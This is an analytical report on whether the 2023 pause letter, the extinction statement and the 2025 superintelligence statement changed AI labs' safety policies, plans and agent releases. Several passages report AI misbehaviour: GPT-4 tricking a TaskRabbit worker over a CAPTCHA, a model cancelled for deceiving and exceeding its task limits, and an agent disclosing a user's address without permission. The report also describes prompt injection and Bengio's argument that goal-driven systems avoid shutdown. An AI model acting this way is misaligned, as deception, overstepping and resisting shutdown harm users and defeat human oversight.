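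The frameworks changed how one lab released its models. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and built classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy spurred it to develop the classifiers and that their cost was reasonable. Nothing public suggests that this work held back a model's release. The extinction statement might have made such a policy easier for a chief executive to defend, but nobody involved has said so.

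Anthropic also departed slightly from its rules in the first year. In its public version log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months.

### Exceptions for competitors

A footnote in Anthropic's first policy contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces that exception through the later versions. The table compares the exception with OpenAI's equivalent.

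| Policy | When the lab must hold back | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | When it can't provide the safeguards its models require | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The same | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When safeguards are too weak for a model's level of danger | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
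| Anthropic, February 2026 | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals can show strong safety and it can't yet match them | Losing the lead, or catching up with the rivals' safeguards |

OpenAI added its exception in the announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" under certain conditions. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes these conditions in full. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

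GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* sets out the sensible idea behind such clauses. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds little danger. But each lab then measures the danger it adds against what the others have released, so once one lab weakens its safeguards, the rest may weaken theirs. OpenAI's last condition would stop it from having the weakest safeguards, but the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

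### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. The board approved the change unanimously. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's summary of the interview.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The danger thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with volunteers took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone.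 Anthropic cited a study by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

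Anthropic split its old policy in two. It will keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and grade itself in public on a list of safety goals. The more demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. It must still delay a model in the two situations in the last row of the table, but both are hard to establish. A lab counts as being in the lead only if it has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have a comparable model. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

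The critics mostly complained about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thought Anthropic was never going to keep the old promises and was glad it had admitted this in advance. But he said the company had still broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another.

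Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. He accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the pause conditions as "very clear" in 2023, said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

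Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had the power to revise the policy. But the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic would have had no reason to write it so narrowly if it meant to continue whenever its rivals were less careful. Most readers would have taken the policy as a promise to pause even if that meant losing some ground to competitors.

Williams and Freund were less troubled than most critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted staff to argue that a model added little risk even when it added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, though they worried that other companies would back away from their own promises without adopting the new reports.

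The old promise may have applied within nine months. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as before.

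At the threshold, the revised policy calls for comprehensive logging of AI development, ambitious security research, alignment tests and reports that outsiders review. It does not require a pause. The earlier policy would have required Anthropic to stop unless it had adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the comparable level. Nobody can say whether that rule would have stopped anything in November, because it applied to what a particular model could do, not to a forecast.

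### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Some critics thought the executives had a commercial motive for signing, because warning that their products might cause extinction also made those products sound powerful. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that suit them and burden their competitors. Altman had asked senators that May for an agency to license the most capable models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that some big technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and use.

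Neither advertising nor regulatory capture explains the whole list of signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent scientists on it, were not selling a chatbot. Meta's absence is evidence against the advertising theory, since Meta also had AI to promote. It fits the capture theory better, because Meta was giving its models away and had more to lose from licensing.

Anthropic has since repeated the warning where it had a different incentive. Its October 2026 share-sale filing warns of "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a document, so its lawyers had a reason to include this one that had nothing to do with attracting customers. (They also had a reason to include risks they thought unlikely.)

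The later record on regulation offers evidence both for and against the claim that large labs wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which counts against the claim, though only weakly, because such a recommendation is easy to make. But several of the laws that followed require labs to publish safety frameworks, which the largest labs already had. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of refusing to back a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. That looks more like an ordinary preference for light rules than a scheme against small competitors. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the competition problem, it should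 be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

### Can anyone hold the signers to it?

Defenders of the statement argue that, whatever the executives' motives, scientists and politicians could raise the subject of extinction without ridicule once the heads of the leading labs had put it beside pandemics and nuclear war. This is plausible, and it was the organisers' main goal, but the effect is difficult to separate from that of everything else that happened that spring, including the pause letter and the success of ChatGPT. Nor did it bring the labs much progress on safety policy. By February 2026, Anthropic believed that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States.

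The other half of the defence is that a signature gives critics something to quote, and critics have quoted the labs' leaders. In November 2026, Max Tegmark and others signed a statement against Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who had signed the extinction statement, as had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that the same research was their "competitive advantage".

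To make its case, however, the Future of Life Institute cited Anthropic's more specific warnings, the company's abandoned promise to pause, and Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, rather than the 2023 sentence. That sentence would have been little use because it does not rule out building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Critics could name the promise Anthropic had broken only because the company had written down when it would stop, four months after Amodei signed the statement.

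## Did the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence change any lab's plans?

The superintelligence statement had no visible effect on what any lab planned to build. Within a week of its release, OpenAI gave dates by which it hoped to have an AI that does AI research by itself, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met the first. Meta and Microsoft kept calling what they wanted to build "superintelligence".

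The signers would lift the prohibition only when scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public strongly supports it. A lab might meet the first condition by solving the technical problem and convincing other scientists, but it would still have to wait for public support. The 2023 pause letter did not require public support.

### Who signed, and who didn't

O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the statement came out on Wednesday 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's catalogue of open letters gives the date as 22 September. That may be a mistake, or the day the institute began collecting names in private.

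Storyboard18's *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence’* (2025) gives one of the earliest signature counts, and the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 by the end of the same day. Within about two weeks the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000, while the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the number at almost 65,000, which its headline rounds up. A later total of 71,390 included 5,000 from an identical petition run by the campaign group Ekō. By spring 2026 the institute reported 134,015.

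The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names, but it contacts only some signers to confirm their signatures. These checks should have kept out most false names like those that embarrassed it in 2023. Most of the later signers were presumably members of the public, so the growth from 1,000 to 134,000 signatures is weak evidence of opinion inside the labs.

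The organisers wanted a broad coalition and got one. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed. Hardin also lists two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. O'Brien describes Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as part of an attempt to reach Trump's supporters while his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. The institute released a poll alongside the statement to show that the public agreed.

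Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" but that the criticism had gone mainstream. He had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He said he felt sorry for them because they were still trapped in the race he had described in 2023. He planned to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the U.S. government stepped in. Some signers of the pause letter had also counted on the government to act.

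Judging by his letters, the heads of the American labs probably knew about the statement before it came out. None of them signed. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted the absence of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk of xAI. Musk had signed the pause letter, and Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement, which left their companies free to carry on. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which several of these companies were openly trying to build.

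Further down the hierarchy a few people did sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts current staff at eight companies:

| Company | Current staff who signed | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | None |
| OpenAI | 4 | None |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None | None |
| z.AI | Chief executive only | Peng Zhang |

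That makes fifteen employees at the three leading American labs. *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, from Stephen's Lighthouse, names one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI. The institute's newsletter also mentions researchers from Meta, which contradicts its own count unless they had already left Meta or left soon afterwards.

Fifteen is a very small number, but it probably understates employees' sympathy for the idea, since signing means publicly asking the government to outlaw a goal of their employer. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Asking for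 tools that might be used later is a much smaller request than asking for a prohibition.

Zhang, who heads the Chinese lab z.AI, is the only head of a company on the institute's list to have signed. z.AI has kept releasing new models since then. He hasn't broken his word, because he promised nothing and nobody claims that z.AI's models are superintelligent.

### What the labs said they would build

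OpenAI offers the clearest comparison because it set dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes a presentation by Altman and Pachocki in the week after the statement. They wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, enough for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity.

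OpenAI must have settled most of the plans in its presentation before 22 October, so the presentation can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind. It shows only that the company saw no reason to hide its plans. The following year is better evidence, since OpenAI had time to reconsider and didn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, announced that the company had reached its intern goal and was keeping its 2028 goal. By "intern" OpenAI means an AI that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for days.

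By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day its research staff worked. But over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

An automated researcher falls outside the signers' definition of superintelligence, because it needn't outperform everyone at persuasion, strategy or law. OpenAI could therefore argue that the prohibition wouldn't apply to its 2028 goal. But such a system is meant to speed up the development of better ones, so the prohibition would leave labs free to take a step that brings them much closer to superintelligence.

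The nearest thing to a reply from a lab came in November 2025, when OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. OpenAI also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. It did not present this as an answer to the signers, but a reader could easily take it for agreement.

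The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, whereas OpenAI had ruled out only its deployment. Under OpenAI's principle, a company could still train a superintelligence and study it, as long as it kept the system away from customers and staff until it was under control. If the danger comes from a system that escapes or deceives its makers while they are still testing it, a rule about deployment would take effect too late.

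By September 2026, OpenAI's language had moved a little closer to the signers'. The company wrote that whether and how to proceed towards recursive self-improvement must depend on "our ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices", which is very close to the statement's two conditions. OpenAI also admitted that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" there. Yet it intends to keep building and to slow or stop when it finds an unacceptable risk, so the burden of proof still falls on whoever wants it to stop. Altman had taken the same position before the Senate in 2023, which is one reason not to attribute the wording to the 2025 statement.

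(OpenAI did pause some training in the summer of 2026, but as it explained at the time, it did so because of a security incident.)

Mark Zuckerberg had already launched Meta Superintelligence Labs to develop "personal superintelligence" when the statement appeared. He was still making the case for it on 28 July 2026, according to *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Axios' summary of the essays that AI executives published that summer. Meta seems to use the term for a very capable assistant that each user controls, which may or may not outperform all humans at nearly everything. A legal ban would need a definition of superintelligence that doesn't depend on how companies use the word.

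Microsoft came closest to a change of name, although the name was for a new team. About two weeks after the statement, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team with a "humanist" aim, meaning AI that serves people and stays within limits. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported the plan alongside OpenAI's post. The public mood that the statement helped to create may have influenced the choice of "humanist". But Microsoft probably would not have founded a superintelligence team that month if it had agreed with the signers.

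Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, names Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as labs pursuing superintelligence. Google DeepMind has not announced a change of plans since. Anthropic was more blunt than these labs about how far it was from meeting the signers' first condition. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said in September 2026 that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

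People at two of the leading labs accept that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, which is most of what the signers believe, but their companies are still working on it. They disagree with the signers about what to do in the meantime.

The organisers also acted as if they had not yet won. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its allies published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the demand for a prohibition with the same two conditions. *Say No To Reckless AI*, Ekō's petition page for the declaration, reproduces a further rule that AI must not be designed so that it can "autonomously self-improve". This rule partly closes the gap that the automated researcher had exposed. By September the institute, which a year earlier had asked for a ban on superintelligence itself, wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Brakel (2026) demanded them in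 *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models.

### Must a call for a ban explain the ban?

Dean Ball complained that the statement lacked detail, but his underlying objection was to the policy it would require. If one country stops, another will build superintelligence as soon as it can, so preventing that would require the power to stop every company and government on earth. Ball thought that a global body with such power would be frightening in itself, and that people who happily signed a short statement would be reluctant to sign the policy needed to carry it out.

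Ball also disliked the conditions for lifting the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Requiring proof of safety first troubled him more, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed. He guessed that the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

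Ball's objection reflects a real problem. Scientists usually learn whether a machine is safe by building and testing it, which the prohibition would rule out. They would have to reach their consensus from theory and experiments on weaker systems. That may be possible, but no one can say in advance what evidence would be enough.

Supporters answered that the statement served a different purpose. Kokotajlo called it basically common sense and agreed that it wasn't a detailed policy proposal. Tegmark compared it with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict.

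Ball has the stronger argument. A country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, but banning superintelligence gives it very little protection if its neighbours keep developing it, so the means of enforcement matter much more. Tegmark is still right that people often agree on a goal before they agree on a law, and members of Congress did later write bills to ban superintelligence.

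The call's vagueness about what counts as superintelligence was convenient for the labs. A lab that plans to have an automated researcher in 2028 can say that it isn't building superintelligence yet. That makes it harder to stigmatise the race, as Tegmark wanted to do, because stigma works best when everyone can see who is building the prohibited thing.

Some signers worried that the demand was too weak because a prohibition starting above human level would come too late. They argued that an AI that could do everything a person can do would become superhuman as soon as its owner gave it faster chips or ran many copies together.

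### What a prohibition would involve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to turn the demand into a policy. It describes what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues presented it at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The four are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

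They start with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. Neither country could do it alone. They estimate that if only American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Nobody can directly measure whether a planned model will be superintelligent, so the coalition would limit the compute used to train it. The limits in the table are in trillions of trillions of calculations.

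| Size of training run | Rule | Models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | No approval needed | Small research models |
| 0.01 to 1 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run | Models well below GPT-4 |
| Above 1 | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4), GPT-4 (about 21), Grok-3 (about 460) |

The signers of the pause letter set their limit at GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set theirs at about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so a company could no longer train even that 2023 model. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

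The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking specialised chips. These are easier to track than software because training a large model takes thousands of them, and they come from a small number of suppliers. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections, informants and spying, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

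Sixteen chips is a strict limit. An H100 can do roughly a thousand trillion calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the prohibited size. But they could reach the lower threshold in under three weeks, so someone breaking the rules could do some medium-sized training undetected on an unmonitored cluster.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests why the coalition would have to monitor all the chips rather than particular models. When OpenAI restricted work on its coming model Astra, the computing power allotted to that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week. But researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only one company's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) over a short period, but a government that restricted one model at a time could expect a similar shift.

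Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 1 trillion trillion calculations today would take about 0.012 trillion trillion in four years, and would fall below the threshold for requiring permission in the fifth. A single discovery can also bring years of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

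The coalition would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, although the proposal calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". The coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs it had approved. The proposal estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor. If a country defied the ban, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

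The researchers also describe what might count as scientific consensus. Before the ban ended, alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. Ending the ban would also require strong controls against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The researchers expect that meeting these conditions could take decades. None of the conditions covers public support, which the signers also require.

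This largely bears out Ball's prediction. A serious prohibition would mean international inspectors in data centres, government checks on what scientists study, and a council dominated by the United States and China. Many of the 134,000 people who signed the statement would surely have hesitated over that. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it under the control of one to ten people. This argument will persuade readers who share their view of the technology, but those who think superintelligence is decades away will be more concerned about the inspections and other controls.

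They don't claim that governments are ready for this, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency. But they also argue against taking too long, because their plan controls training and assumes that nobody has yet trained an AI that can do a substantial part of AI research. Once such a system exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would be far more intrusive. OpenAI's research intern still works under human direction, but the company plans to remove that limitation by March 2028.

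## Did any of the statements slow the building of autonomous agents?

Labs have kept releasing agents since the spring of 2023, and nothing public suggests that any of the three statements delayed or stopped one. None of the statements asked labs to slow their work on agents. All three concern how large or how intelligent AI becomes. They don't limit which tools engineers give an agent or how many steps it may take before a person checks its work, though both also affect what it can do.

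### What the texts leave out

The pause letter came closest. Its signers asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and they wanted regulators to track highly capable systems, which could have included agents. But the only immediate step they demanded was a pause in training. They also urged labs to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and "loyal", which labs could have read as support for building better assistants.

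The organisers knew that a model could act on the world. The Future of Life Institute mentioned, in its answers to questions about the letter, that GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. But the pause would not have applied to GPT-4, because it was already on the market.

The extinction statement is too short to mention products. In the preamble to the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute welcomed "innovative AI tools" and contrasted them with superintelligence. An agent that books travel fits neither description well. It chooses its own steps, which a tool doesn't do, but it is nowhere near outperforming all humans at everything. The institute has warned about agents elsewhere, for example in Anthony Aguirre's study *Control Inversion*, but signing the statement did not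 mean endorsing that argument.

### Why a limit on training size misses agents

On 23 March 2023, one day after the date on the pause letter, OpenAI showed how little an agent depends on a larger model. It announced plugins, which let its existing models use outside services (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). OpenAI put a description of each available tool into the conversation, and the model could then send requests to that tool. For instance, a user could ask ChatGPT to look for flights through the travel site KAYAK. OpenAI also added a web browser and a tool for running code.

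People outside the AI labs could also build agents. On 30 March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that had GPT-4 set itself subtasks and work through them in a loop. It often got stuck, but anyone with access to GPT-4 could run it.

A lab can go further by training an existing model to act. Engineers give it tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. They let it make many attempts, then adjust it to make the sequences of steps that worked more likely. This adds compute, but the total can stay well below GPT-4's. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used a similar method in early 2025 to train its R1 model to work through long problems. R1 took roughly a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 and was much better at mathematics and programming. It wasn't sold as an agent, but an agent needs the same ability to plan and to detect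 its own mistakes.

The signers asked for a pause of only six months, and a lab could spend those months making its models more autonomous without training anything bigger than GPT-4. Altman pointed to this gap in April 2023 when he complained that the letter ignored what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. A permanent limit at GPT-4's size would probably still have slowed agents. Some later models are much larger, and larger models tend to make fewer mistakes, though outsiders can't tell how much of later models' improvement came from size.

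### From plugins to personal agents

| Date | Release or statement | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | The model can use outside services, read web pages and run code |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| 13 June 2023 | Function calling (OpenAI) | Developers can connect the model to their own software |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | The model looks at a screen, moves the cursor and types |
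| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | An agent for consumers that works in its own browser |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | An agent that edits and runs a programmer's code |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Browsing, research and running code in one agent |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas (OpenAI) | A web browser with an agent built in |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | |
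| 8 September 2026 | Muse (Meta) | A personal agent that keeps working towards a user's goals |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Always-on agents with their own computers and access to over 4,000 apps |

OpenAI launched function calling and opened plugins to all paying subscribers during the six-month pause the letter requested. It could have done both even if every lab had complied with the letter.

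The early products had restrictions that labs later relaxed. OpenAI's 2023 browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, because the company thought that transactions raised more security and safety problems. In 2026 Meta advertised an agent, Muse, that can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). OpenAI has kept part of its old rule for its Dots agents. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), an agent doing unrequested research can only read, purchases need the user's approval, and users must change their own passwords.

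### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures progress by timing people with the right skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

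| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks |

The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

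The horizon did not grow between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (the first two rows), which might suggest a slowdown. OpenAI's wait before training a larger model may have contributed, but that wait began before the pause letter. The horizon rose steeply once labs had learned to train models on long chains of reasoning in late 2024, and it kept rising after the superintelligence statement.

The time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and explains that METR has few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for some of them are guesses. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculates the results to allow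 for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

That isn't nearly enough to erase the trend. The increase from 4 minutes to 27 hours is about 400-fold, and it would still be about 75-fold if the first figure were 2.3 times too low and the last 2.3 times too high. A 50% success rate is a low standard for a product, though. At 80%, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour.

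### Why labs held some agents back

Labs have delayed or withdrawn agents a few times. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing on 3 July 2023 because it was worried about copyright. It said that browsing sometimes displayed the full text of web pages and that it wanted to "do right by content owners". Browsing returned in late September, around the time the pause requested in the letter would have ended (22 September), but OpenAI's stated reason for the shutdown was unrelated to the letter.

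OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic released computer use. The Information reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had hesitated because of prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions and the agent obeys them as if its user had written them. OpenAI's testers had found the same weakness in ChatGPT plugins in 2023, along with ways to send fraudulent emails. OpenAI gave their findings as one reason for introducing plugins gradually.

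In the costliest case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to improve most on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed the limits of its task.

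OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, a valuable model, because of how autonomously it behaved. The test results are enough to explain that decision without the influence of an open letter. OpenAI also didn't hold back all its agents, since it launched Dots the next day, running on the older GPT-6 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

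Once an agent is on sale, other companies can restrict it. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, complaining that the agent did not identify itself properly, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is also trying to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon has commercial reasons for doing this, but it has done more to limit what agents can do than the signers of the three statements.

The labs have argued for releasing agents early. When OpenAI launched plugins, it said that gradual release would let it study their safety in real use. Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that it was better to introduce computer use while its models were still fairly weak. Early release makes sense if developers learn to control agents at least as fast as the agents improve. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 in testing, before any customer used it, but Muse gave a user's home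 address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over.

### Bengio's case for AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio signed all three statements, then went further than any of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Present training methods can also produce goals that nobody intended. Bengio and his co-authors therefore propose building intelligent systems that have no goals.

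They call their alternative Scientist AI. One part would propose theories to explain the available data and estimate the probability of each. A second part would answer questions by weighing the answers that the different theories give. The system would be designed to estimate how likely something is to be true, not to please its user or bring anything about in the world.

Such a system could also supervise agents. Suppose an agent wants to delete a company's old database, and the company refuses any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Scientist AI estimates the chance at 3%, so a separate program blocks the deletion. (The figures are invented.)

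But people can turn a system that answers questions into an agent. A programmer could ask the system which action would most likely achieve some goal, carry out that action automatically, and ask again. OpenAI had done something similar when it attached plugins to a model that could only write text. So Bengio's proposal also needs a rule about what people may build around the model, and the statements he signed contain no rule of that kind.

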